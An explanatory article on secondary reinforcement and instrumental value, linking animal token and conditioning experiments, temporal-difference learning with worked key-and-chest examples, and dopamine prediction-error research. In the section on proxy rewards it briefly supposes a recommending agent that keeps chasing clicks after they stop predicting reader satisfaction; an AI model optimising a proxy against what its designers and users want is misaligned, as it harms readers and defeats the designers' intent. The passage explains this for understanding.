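# Secondary reinforcement and instrumental value in learning agents

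## What are primary rewards, secondary reinforcers and instrumental value?

A secondary reinforcer is something that an animal or a machine will work for because it has learned that reward tends to follow. For example, a chimpanzee will lift weights to earn a poker chip that it can exchange for food. Psychologists were testing this idea on animals by the 1930s, and computer scientists took it up around 1960 for programs that learn from reward. It matters for these programs because reward is often rare and late, so much of what they do from moment to moment depends on learned guesses about where reward lies. The people who build such a program, and perhaps the program too, can easily confuse these guesses with the reward itself.

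### Chips and grapes

The psychologist John Wolfe ran the classic token experiment at Yale and published it in 1936. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, count it among the earliest attempts to use a secondary reinforcer. Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine, which delivered one grape for each white chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account, the animals at first found the chips less interesting than their toys, but once they had bought grapes with the chips, they stole chips from one another. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but bought nothing. The chimpanzees grabbed both slugs and chips the first time, but within a few days they left the slugs on the floor.

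Wolfe then tested whether they would work for chips. He gave them a second machine with a weighted handle, where each lift delivered one grape. Once they had mastered it, he loaded it with chips that they could spend later, and they kept lifting. Moos, a six-year-old male, collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. When the machine held brass slugs, none of them worked. The magazine's account, in which the animals worked for chips as readily as for grapes, is a little too neat. De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange*, report that three of Wolfe's chimpanzees performed about equally well for food and for tokens, and a fourth did better for food.

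The grape here is a primary reward and the chip a secondary reinforcer. A chimpanzee values food without having to learn to. The chip strengthens behaviour only because it has come to predict food, and psychologists also call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace the two terms to Clark Hull's drive theory, in which a neutral stimulus that is repeatedly paired with a primary reinforcer gains some of its power. They add that the signal that drives learning comes from the animal's own body when it gets the grape, not from the grape itself. In a machine, the primary reward is also a signal, usually a single number per time step, and is whatever the designer built the machine to maximise.

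In Wolfe's experiment, how much the chimpanzees wanted a chip depended closely on what it could buy. They came to prefer blue chips, which were worth two grapes, to white ones. Red chips bought water, and thirsty animals chose them over both white and blue. A yellow chip bought a ride home on the experimenter's back. Bula was buying grapes with blue chips, but she seized a yellow one the moment Wolfe put a white rat on the floor beside her. Having chips already also reduced work: Moos usually lifted the handle at least a hundred times when he had none, but only thirteen times when Wolfe gave him thirty beforehand. Delay mattered for at least one animal. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once and stopped when he had to keep it for an hour, while Moos and Bimba would work for chips they could not spend until the next day.

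Instrumental value is the value that a thing or situation has because of the rewards that can be reached from it. It changes when the rewards change and should disappear when they do, a loss psychologists call extinction. De Petrillo and colleagues observed this in six capuchin monkeys. They stopped giving food in exchange for a token that had earned food in earlier studies, and the monkeys took longer to hand it over from session to session until they stopped. In a later test, with forty items scattered on the floor, the monkeys exchanged many more of the tokens that still earned food. They exchanged about as few of the tokens that no longer did as of trinkets that had never earned any. A new kind of token that earned food did as well as the familiar kind, so familiarity did not explain why the monkeys found a token attractive.

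Animals do not always track instrumental value this well. In a 1937 study, a capuchin in San Diego kept handing in chips for bread, which he would not eat, and chips that got him nothing. I would not conclude much from this, because he was only one monkey and was already in the habit of bartering at the zoo before psychologists studied him.

That makes him thin evidence of a general failure.

### The same idea in symbols

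Designers of learning programs needed something more exact than "pull". They describe an agent, the decision-maker, which moves through a series of situations called states and chooses an action in each. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) write the state at time step t as Sₜ, the action as Aₜ and the reward as Rₜ. The reward that follows action Aₜ arrives one step later, as Rₜ₊₁.

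- A **policy** is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.
- The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that a reward r that comes k steps after the next one counts as γᵏr.
- The **return** is the sum of future rewards after this shrinking: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …
- The **value** of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy: vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved.

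In a simple example, an agent in the start state can take a key, which gives no reward. Once it has the key, it can open a chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's policy is to take the key and then open the chest. Under this policy, the state where the agent holds the key has value 10, because opening the chest gives 10 and no rewards follow. The start state has value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward of 10 comes one step later. If the agent had to walk down a corridor before reaching the start, the corridor would have value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

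Like Wolfe's poker chip, the key gives a reward of 0, and its value of 10 is entirely instrumental. The reward in the chest is the agent's terminal goal, which it seeks as an end in itself, and getting the key is an instrumental goal, which it seeks as a means to that reward. The key's value of 10 counts the same reward as the 10 in the chest, so an agent that takes the key and opens the chest collects 10 in total, not 20.

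Value depends on the policy as well as on the world. The key is worth 0 to an agent that picks it up and then never opens the chest. The formula defines a state's true value under a policy, but an agent at the beginning of its life doesn't know that value and has to work with estimates, which can be wrong. Beran and Parrish describe a study in which ten capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and a group of one to five tokens worth one piece each. All ten had learned that tokens lead to food, but only four made the choices that brought the most. The other six had the amounts wrong. Four of them stuck to the single three-piece token even when the alternative was four or five one-piece tokens, and two chose the larger group even when it brought less food.

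### Minsky's unit U

Minsky's 1961 survey of the young field of artificial intelligence, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, included a short section on secondary reinforcement. He started with a simpler machine that tries out responses and receives a reward signal from a Trainer when things go well. Each reward makes the machine more likely to repeat its recent choice. If p is the probability of turning right and the Trainer wants right turns, a reward replaces p with qp + (1 − q), where q is a number between 0 and 1. With q at 0.9, a machine that turns right half the time will do so 55% of the time after one reward. The Trainer only has to recognise success and need not know how to solve the problem.

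That last feature is convenient, but it also limits the design. A Trainer who can recognise only a finished solution has nothing to reward until the machine finds one by chance. Minsky called this problem the "mesa phenomenon". On hard problems, most small changes to a program make no difference to its performance and a few make an enormous difference, so the learner has no gradual improvements to guide its search. In the key-and-chest world, an agent that learned only from opening the chest would get no credit for picking up the key until it had happened to do both in order. This is manageable with two steps but much harder in a game of chess, which takes many more.

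Minsky added a unit, U, that learns to do part of the Trainer's job. U learns which signals from the environment tend to come before the Trainer's reinforcement, and when one of them appears, U sends out the same reinforcement. It learns by association, as Pavlov's dogs learned about the bell, and not by trial and error. The machine can then reward itself along the way, for instance when it solves a subproblem. Minsky also let U's own signals help train U. A signal that comes before the key could then become reinforcing through its association with the key, as the key had through its association with the chest, and the machine might handle whole chains of subproblems. He thought that, in principle, it could eventually do without the Trainer.

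Minsky attached two warnings to this, and both still apply. The first is that if U's output can train U, a positive feedback loop can form in which reinforcement circulates without any coming in from outside. Suppose the agent can put the key down and go back to the start. The start and the key now each lead to the other, so each can keep strengthening U's response to the other while the chest stays shut. Minsky wrote that something must be done to stabilise the system but did not say what. He suspected that this difficulty might explain why experimenters had such trouble demonstrating long chains of this sort in lower animals.

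The definition of value in the previous part rules out the loop in theory. If two states give no reward and lead only to each other, each is worth 0.9 times the other, and so 0.81 times itself, which is only possible if both are worth 0. But Minsky's U reproduced reinforcement without this discount. A learner that does discount still has to bring its estimates into line with the definition, and how it does so depends on the learning rule.

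Minsky's second warning was that, in a machine with this much autonomy, the values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition". The problems U learned on limit how good it can be. A signal that went with success in training may not go with it later, and a machine that has detached itself from its Trainer cannot detect the change. Wolfe's chimpanzees, by contrast, kept taking their chips to the vending machine, so they would have found out if the white chips had stopped buying grapes. Extinction requires continued contact with the source of primary reward, because the absence of that reward corrects the learned value.

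### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, scored board positions with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the moves best for itself and its opponent would pick the moves worst for it. The program therefore had two scores for the same position, one directly from the formula and one from the search. Minsky reports that Samuel named the difference between them Delta and used its sign as the reinforcement signal for adjusting the weights. If the formula gave a position 3 and the search gave it 5, the formula was scoring positions of that kind too low.

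Samuel's method sped up learning because the program could learn from each move instead of only from the result of each game. It also eased the problem of deciding which of a game's many moves deserve credit for the result, which Minsky called the credit-assignment problem. Barto (2019), in a historical article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, sees the method as a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, in which an agent uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Barto writes that the program learned to play better than Samuel but never reached expert level.

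However, two evaluations can agree and both be wrong. A formula that gave every position the same score would produce a Delta of zero everywhere without distinguishing good positions from bad ones, so the scores must also be tied to the game. Barto describes the aim of Samuel's learning as better play "as measured by piece advantage", which means having more pieces than the opponent. Piece advantage is closely related to winning but is not the same thing.

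### Primary for whom?

Samuel wanted a program that won, but he had it improve its piece advantage, which usually accompanies winning. To him, piece advantage was a sign of winning, much as a chip is a sign of a grape. For the program, however, it was part of the standard by which it learned, not something it had come to like because experience taught it that extra pieces lead to wins.

The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designer or user wants, while the primary reward is the one the agent actually maximises. If the true reward is hard to measure or comes too late, the designer may give the agent a different function, called a proxy reward, which is then the agent's primary reward.

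Clicks are an everyday example. Suppose a company wants readers to find articles worth reading, and rewards its recommending agent with one point per click. The company treats a click as evidence that a reader is satisfied, but for the agent the click is a primary reward, like the grape for the capuchins. The difference would show if clicks stopped predicting satisfaction. An agent rewarded for satisfaction, which had learned to seek clicks because they predicted it, would eventually stop working for them, as the capuchins stopped handing over tokens that no longer earned grapes. An agent rewarded for clicks would continue, because it would still be getting the reward it expected.

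Psychologists have used much the same test on animals. Hull's theory implied that exploration is a secondary reinforcer, which animals learn to value because it has led to food or safety. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The opportunity to explore also remains rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses its effect unless primary reward still follows it at least some of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is a primary reward, even though animals probably evolved to find it rewarding because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

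They turn this into a method for designing agents. A fitness function scores how well an agent's whole life went by the designer's standard. The agent learns from a separate reward function rather than maximising fitness directly, and the designer searches for the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness. This reward function may reward things that are only indirectly connected with fitness, such as exploration. A designer may therefore have good reason to want the primary reward to differ from the true reward. But the agent will pursue whatever the reward function rewards without needing a further reason, and experience will not teach it to stop.

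## How does an agent learn which states predict reward?

A designer fixes an agent's primary reward, but the agent has to learn from experience where that reward lies. The simplest way, called the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until an episode ends, work out the return that followed each state, and move the estimate for that state towards it. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, the agent corrects an estimate after every step, using its estimate for the state it has just reached.

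Sutton and Barto explain the difference between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning with a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later she is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. A temporal-difference learner would start raising its original estimate towards 50 while still in traffic, but a Monte Carlo learner would have to get home first. Correcting one prediction using a later one is called bootstrapping.

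### The rule, worked through

Suppose the agent leaves state Sₜ, receives reward Rₜ₊₁ and arrives in state Sₜ₊₁. Write V(S) for its current estimate of the value of a state. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The first two terms are what the old state now looks to have been worth: the reward that came, plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The last term is what the agent had predicted. It then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error:

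V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, the newest evidence makes up half of the estimate, the evidence before that a quarter, and so on. A smaller step size gives more weight to old experience. V of the final state of an episode is 0, because no reward can follow.

The key-and-chest world from earlier has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0. In the first episode, taking the key produces no error because the estimates for the start and the key are both 0. Opening the chest produces an error of 10, which raises the key's estimate to 5. The start's estimate stays at 0 because the agent had already left the start when the reward came.

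In the second episode, the agent takes the key again and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The start's value rises to 2.25. The chest then gives a reward of 10 where the agent had predicted 5, so the key's value rises to 7.5.

| Episode | Error on taking the key | Start afterwards | Error on opening the chest | Key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
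| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

The estimates approach the true values, 10 for the key and 9 for the start. After ten episodes they are 9.99 and 8.90. The start's estimate lags because it is updated from the key's estimate, which is still too low. In a long chain of states, this one-step rule extends the reward's effect back by only one state per episode.

A Monte Carlo learner with the same step size would do better here. Its return from the start would be 9 in every episode, so its estimate for the start would reach 7.875 after three episodes, compared with 4.5. Bootstrapping helps when outcomes vary by chance. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has seen eight episodes. Seven began in state B and ended at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. The eighth began in state A, moved to B without reward, and ended with no reward.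 Six of the eight visits to B ended in reward, so B is worth about ¾. What is A worth?

A Monte Carlo learner would estimate A's value as 0, since the only episode that passed through A gave no reward. A temporal-difference learner that went over the same eight episodes until its estimates settled would estimate it as ¾, because A led to B and B is usually followed by reward. The second estimate should predict new episodes better, provided that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If coming from A makes reward after B less likely in some way that the agent can't observe, the Monte Carlo estimate may be better.

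Sutton and Barto also compared the two methods on a row of five states. The agent starts in the middle, moves left or right at random, and gets a reward of 1 only if it leaves at the right-hand end. The true values run from 1/6 to 5/6. Averaged over 100 runs, temporal-difference learning had the smaller error throughout. When they wrote in 2018, nobody had proved that temporal-difference learning is faster in general, though it usually was in practice on problems that involve chance.

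### A rise in prediction counts like a reward

The 4.5 in the second episode is secondary reinforcement. The agent received no reward when it took the key, yet its estimate for the start rose just as it would have if the key had given a reward of 4.5 and had no value of its own. The rule adds the reward to the change in prediction, and later steps use only the sum. Sutton and Barto write that the change in prediction has "the same status" as the reward. They call the reward the primary part of the error and the change in prediction, γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), the conditioned part. The chest's error of 10 in the first episode was all primary. In the second episode, its error combined a primary part of 10 with a conditioned part of −5.

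Over a whole episode, the chest's reward still counts only once. If the estimates stay fixed at 2.25 for the start and 7.5 for the key during an episode, taking the key produces an error of 4.5 and opening the chest produces an error of 2.5. The second error comes a step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and the two add up to 6.75. This equals the return of 9 minus the 2.25 predicted at the start. The key's estimate cancels because it is added when the agent takes the key and subtracted when the agent uses it.

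The same thing happens if the key's estimate is badly wrong. At 30, taking the key would produce an error of 24.75 and opening the chest an error of −20, which discounts to −18. The sum is 6.75 again. In general, as long as the estimates hold still, the discounted errors of an episode add up to the return minus the first prediction:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G₀ − V(S₀)

A false prediction can strengthen the step that leads to it, but the following step cancels that gain if the agent takes it and the learning rule updates on it.

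The rule also stops Minsky's feedback loop in two ways. Discounting alone would not stop it. Suppose the agent has learned the correct values, 9 for the start and 10 for the key, and then only picks the key up and puts it down again. A rule that added discounted predictions without subtracting the old one would raise the start's value from 9 to 13.5, then the key's from 10 to 16.1, and so on without limit.

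With the subtraction but no discount, the estimates stop growing. The start's estimate rises to 9.5, the key's falls to 9.75, and the two converge on about 9.67, where they stay. The predictions then match, although no reward supports either of them. Discounting prevents this. With γ at 0.9, going back to the start from the key produces an error of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, and the key's estimate falls to 9.05. The start's estimate then falls to 8.57 and the key's to 8.38, and both keep falling toward 0.

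### When the estimates settle and when they blow up

Mathematicians have proved that the method works when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and follows a fixed policy. With a small enough constant step size, the estimates converge on average to the true values. They converge with probability 1 if the step size instead shrinks over time, slowly enough that the agent can still correct a bad early guess but fast enough that chance variation averages out.

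With a constant step size and random rewards, the estimates keep moving. If the chest gave a reward of 20 half the time and nothing the other half, the key would still be worth 10. But an estimate that had reached 10 would move to 15 or 5 after the next episode, and it would keep moving after that. The constant step size also keeps the agent able to learn. If the step size had shrunk to almost nothing, a change in the chest's contents would hardly affect the estimate.

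Keeping a separate estimate for each state is only practical in small worlds. Checkers has far too many positions, so Samuel used a weighted sum of features. This is function approximation, in which a few adjustable weights produce the estimates for a great many states. Changing a weight to correct one state's estimate therefore changes others too. Sutton and Barto use two states to show how this can go wrong. The first state's estimated value is w and the second's is 2w, where w is a single shared weight. The first state always leads to the second, with no reward.

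Suppose the agent estimates the value of one state as w and the next as 2w, where w starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. When the agent moves from the first state to the second without reward, the error is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. The first state looks undervalued, so the rule raises w to 10.8. That also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, so the next time the error is 8.64. Each repetition multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred repetitions, w is about 22,000, even though the agent has never received any reward. This growth happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

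In the example, w grows partly because the agent learns repeatedly from the first step and never from the next. If it also learned from what happens after the second state, it would soon find no reward there and bring w back down. This can happen in off-policy learning, where the agent evaluates one policy using experience from another. The agent may leave the second state by an action that the evaluated policy would never take, and the learning rule must then ignore that step.

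Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. They argue that any two can be made safe together, but that combining all three creates a danger of divergence. This can happen even when the features can represent the true values exactly, as in a counterexample that Baird published in 1995. It has seven states and eight weights, and every reward is 0, so every true value is also 0. The agent evaluates a policy that always takes one of two actions, but its own behavior takes the other action six times in seven. The weights then grow without limit at any step size.

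Giving up any member of the triad has drawbacks. Large problems need function approximation. Without bootstrapping, an agent has to store everything until the final outcome, and it often learns more slowly. Off-policy learning is the easiest to drop, but an agent needs it to learn about many possible ways of behaving from one stream of experience. Combining all three does not always cause divergence. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning, a widely used off-policy method, had diverged when the agent's behaviour stayed close to the policy it was learning about, though nobody had proved that it could not.

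### Emptying the chest

In the small world, after learning is complete, the key has a value of 10 and the start has a value of 9. Somebody then empties the chest. When the agent next takes the key, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so the start's value stays at 9. The agent then opens the chest and finds nothing, which produces an error of −10 and lowers the key's value to 5.

In the next episode, taking the key produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, which lowers the start's value to 6.75. The key's value falls to 2.5. The loss travels backwards one state at a time, as the original learning did, so for one episode the agent values the start at 9 and the key at 5, even though the key is the only way to reach any reward.

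This is how the rule produces extinction. An agent that stopped visiting the chest after two empty episodes would keep its estimates of 6.75 and 2.5 indefinitely, because the rule updates only the estimates for states the agent visits. It would also not find out if somebody refilled the chest.

Extinction explains an old difficulty with chains of secondary reinforcers. One of Pavlov's assistants taught a dog that food followed the sound of a metronome, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome and no food. After ten such trials the dog salivated at the square, which had never come before food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. Each trial is also an extinction trial for the metronome, because no food follows the metronome.

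The chest world behaves in the same way. Suppose the agent has fully learned the key's value, 10, and the designer then empties the chest and opens a side door that leads straight to the key. The agent has never used the door, so the door's estimated value starts at 0. The first time the agent goes through, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and the door's value rises to 4.5, even though the chest was already empty when the door opened. The value later falls. The table compares this with ordinary extinction, where the agent enters from the old start.

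| Empty-chest episode | Key | Old start | New side door |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.69 | 1.41 |

Sutton and Barto ran the corresponding simulation with a version of temporal-difference learning they had built to model animal conditioning. They first trained one stimulus as a predictor until its strength reached 1.65. Then they presented a new stimulus before it and left out the primary reinforcer. The new stimulus gained strength, peaked, and then declined as the first stimulus lost strength. They report the same pattern in animals.

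Mixing in some trials where the reward still comes fixes this. If the designer refills the chest for a single episode after the second empty one, and starts the agent at the key, the key's estimate rises from 2.5 to 6.25. The next time the agent uses the side door, the door's estimate rises to 5.06 instead of falling. Long chains do seem possible in animals when conditions maintain their motivation. Finch and Culler reported in 1934 that they had reached fifth-order conditioning in dogs, with foreleg withdrawal as the response. Minsky suspected that runaway feedback made such chains hard to show in animals, but extinction seems a more likely explanation.

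Second-order conditioning also distinguishes the temporal-difference model from the earlier Rescorla–Wagner model. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between the reward they get on a trial and the reward they predicted from all the stimuli present. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, explain why this model fails to account for Pavlov's square. On a trial with the square and the metronome but no food, the animal predicts food and gets none, so the error is negative and the square should acquire negative value. The Rescorla–Wagner model treats the trial as a single moment, whereas the temporal-difference model has an error at each moment within the trial, and that error is positive when the metronome starts.

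The older model's great success was explaining blocking. If a rabbit has learned that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye, and the experimenter then adds a light that comes on with the tone, the rabbit learns little or nothing about the light. The tone already predicts the puff, so there is no error left to learn from. The temporal-difference model also explains blocking, but it made a further, untested prediction that if the added stimulus begins before the tone, the rabbit should learn about it and the tone should lose strength. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987. Their result supports the model more strongly than a good fit to results its builders already knew about.

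### Dopamine in monkeys

The best-known biological evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal each other. Most dopamine neurons sit in two small clusters in the midbrain, and each has a branching fibre with around half a million points of contact. This makes them good candidates for broadcasting a single number, such as an error, to much of the brain.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combines recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the mathematics of temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice,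 the neurons' firing rate fell well below normal at the moment the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways.

Each of these results has a counterpart in the chest world. In the first episode, the only error is 10, and it occurs at the reward. After full learning, the reward produces no error, and an empty chest produces an error of −10. The burst at the light corresponds to the agent's arrival at the start. If the agent arrives after a pause of unpredictable length, during which its estimate is close to 0, the error is about 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. No earlier event can come to predict the reward, because none signals when the episode will begin.

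Schultz's group later gave the monkeys another cue one second before the light. This cue indicated which of two levers would produce juice. The neurons' responses moved again, from the light to the new cue, with almost none left at the light. Another experiment changed the timing of the juice. Neurons that had stopped responding to a predicted drop responded again if it came half a second early or late. Their firing dipped at the usual time only when the drop was late, because an early drop had already arrived by then.

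A neuron that signalled only that a reward was coming or had arrived might do some of this without computing an error. Experiments that vary the prediction while holding the reward constant better distinguish these possibilities. Daw and Tobler describe a 2003 experiment in which Fiorillo and colleagues showed monkeys five images, followed by juice with probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The less likely the juice was, the stronger the response to it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports a blocking test in which omitting the reward after a blocked stimulus produced no dip, because the animal had not learned to predict reward from that stimulus, while giving a reward produced a burst. In another test, one stimulus signalled that an otherwise reliable cue would go unrewarded. The missing reward then caused no dip, and an unexpected reward caused a strong burst.

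The fit is imperfect and depends partly on assumptions about how the brain keeps time. To reproduce the dip at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate internal signal for every time step after the light, each with its own weight. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this. They also had to add a background rate to the error, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Later work has found that dopamine neurons with different targets respond differently, which fits poorly with the idea that the same error is sent everywhere.

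### Switching the signal off

Recordings cannot show that the bursts cause learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the evidence as largely correlative until researchers could control these neurons directly. They now do so with optogenetics, inserting light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons and then turning those neurons on or off with flashes of light, with millisecond precision. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues set off bursts in rats' dopamine neurons at the moment when an expected reward failed to arrive. The rats kept responding when they would normally have begun to stop. Artificial bursts also made rats learn about a stimulus when blocking would otherwise have prevented it.

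For secondary reinforcement, the crucial signal is the one a cue evokes. Maes and colleagues tested it in 2020 with a second-order design, which *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes. Rats first learned that a tone predicted food. The experimenters then presented a light followed by the tone, and silenced midbrain dopamine neurons during the transition from light to tone. This transition corresponds to the moment in the chest world when the agent goes through the side door and finds the key. Afterwards, the light was less effective at making the rats respond as if food were coming. The burst at a learned cue therefore seems to make the animal learn about whatever came before the cue, as the 4.5 does in the algorithm.

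Researchers disagree more about what the animal learns from the burst. In temporal-difference learning, it learns a value for the light, a number that doesn't specify whether a tone or food will follow. But a rat might instead learn that the light leads to the tone, and infer from this that food may follow. Silencing the neurons could disrupt either kind of learning. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) reject the first interpretation in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. "Model-free" means learning such values without learning which events lead to which. If they are right, dopamine could still signal prediction errors, but the errors would be about more than reward.

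The dopamine burst at a cue also appears to affect behaviour immediately, apart from any learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* applies temporal-difference models to an experiment in which researchers excited dopamine neurons as a cue came on. The animals licked a great deal in anticipation if the cue had been paired with reward, but little if it had not, so stimulation alone was not enough to produce licking. According to the analysis, both the prediction error and the cue's value directly affect licking. This complicates any experiment that measures learning by what an animal does while its dopamine neurons are being manipulated. Maes and colleagues' result is less affected, because the light's loss of power showed up after the manipulation.

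In 2022, Jeong and colleagues posed a more basic challenge with a retrospective account, in which an animal starts from a reward and looks back to what came before it. If a bell rings a hundred times, food follows fifty of the rings, and food never comes without the bell, then the chance that food follows a bell is 50%, but the chance that a bell preceded the food is 100%. In the lever task with a well-trained monkey, nearly every light led to juice and nearly every drop of juice followed a light. Both probabilities were close to 100%, so the shift of the burst from juice to light cannot by itself show which account is right.

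The temporal-difference account has since gained support from work on the circuit that might compute the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that, in an experimental group of five mice, using flashes of light to stimulate part of the striatum, the main region to which these dopamine neurons send their output, produced dopamine activity that looked like temporal-difference errors. The result suggests that the brain has wiring suited to subtracting one prediction from the next, which is the part of the rule that turns a learned cue into a reinforcer. The predictions themselves could still come from looking back, and the dispute over dopamine's role in learning remains open.

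## Why does an agent work to reach states that pay nothing themselves?

An agent works to reach a state that gives no reward itself if it predicts more reward from going through that state than from going anywhere else. In the key-and-chest world, taking the key gives a reward of 0 and opening the chest gives 10, but so far no other reward has competed with the chest. Suppose the designer now puts a snack next to the key. Eating it gives a reward of 4 immediately and ends the episode, so an agent that eats the snack never gets to the chest.

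### What an action is worth

To choose between the key and the snack, the agent needs a number for each action as well as for each state. The **action value** qπ(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. That return is the next reward plus everything that comes later, so the action value splits into two parts:

qπ(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γvπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

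This is the Bellman equation for action values, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two actions at the start compare as follows:

- taking the key: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- eating the snack: 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4

The agent therefore passes up the snack. The key's value of 9 comes entirely from the second part of the equation and the snack's value of 4 entirely from the first, but the choice depends only on the totals.

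The agent would eat the snack instead if the chest held less than about 4.44, or if the discount factor were below 0.4. It would also eat the snack if the chest were too far from the key. With seven extra steps between them, taking the key is still worth 4.30, but with eight it is worth 3.87, which is less than the snack.

If the agent always acts as well as possible, the value of the next state is the highest action value available there. Writing q\* for action values under such an optimal policy gives

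q\*(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γ max q\*(Sₜ₊₁, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ that the agent could take next. An agent that knew q\* could behave optimally by comparing a few numbers in its current state, without thinking about the future at all.

### Choosing the highest action value

Q-learning estimates q\* from experience. It applies the temporal-difference rule to actions, using the highest estimate in the new state to predict later reward. The agent can then take the action with the highest estimate.

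This can go wrong at the beginning. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the agent eats the snack first. The snack's estimate rises to 2 while the key's stays at 0, so an agent that always chose the action with the higher estimate would eat snacks forever. The agent therefore has to sometimes try actions that look worse. Three trips to the chest are enough here, because they raise the estimate for taking the key to 4.5, which is higher than the snack's estimate can ever get.

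Designers often arrange such trials by making some choices random. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, did this with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate action values. The probability of a random choice fell from 100% to 5% over the first 32,768 steps.

The same comparison works for whole courses of action. Lintunen and Machado built an agent called Wayfarer in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). It chooses among single joystick actions and options, which are learned routines that take control for several steps. One network learns the options from a reward for moving through the game's large-scale layout, which is unrelated to the score. A second network estimates how many points will follow from each action or option, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The second network's training target is the reward over the next few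 steps plus the discounted estimate for the best choice after that.

The second network will therefore give an option a high value even if it leads to a state that earns no points, as long as points tend to follow. Wayfarer seemed to favour options at the edge of familiar territory and to return to single actions as it learned the area. Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The largest gains came in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

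### Letting the error train the policy

An actor-critic agent stores its policy separately from its predictions. The actor holds the probability of each action, and the critic learns state values by the temporal-difference rule. After each step, the critic's error also adjusts the actor, making the action just taken more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the actor takes the key half the time and eats the snack half the time. The critic has learned that holding the key is worth 10 and that the start is worth 6.5, the average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for taking the key and 4 for eating the snack. Taking the key then produces an error of 9 − 6.5 = 2.5, and eating the snack produces an error of 4 − 6.5 = −2.5. Eating the snack therefore makes the agent less likely to eat it again, even though the reward is positive, because 4 is less than the start's value of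 6.5. In the usual version, with a step size of 0.1 for the actor, either action raises the probability of taking the key from 50% to 56%.

As the agent takes the key more often, the critic's estimate for the start rises towards 9, so the error for taking the key shrinks to 0 and the error for eating the snack falls to −5. How a reward affects behaviour depends on what the agent had predicted.

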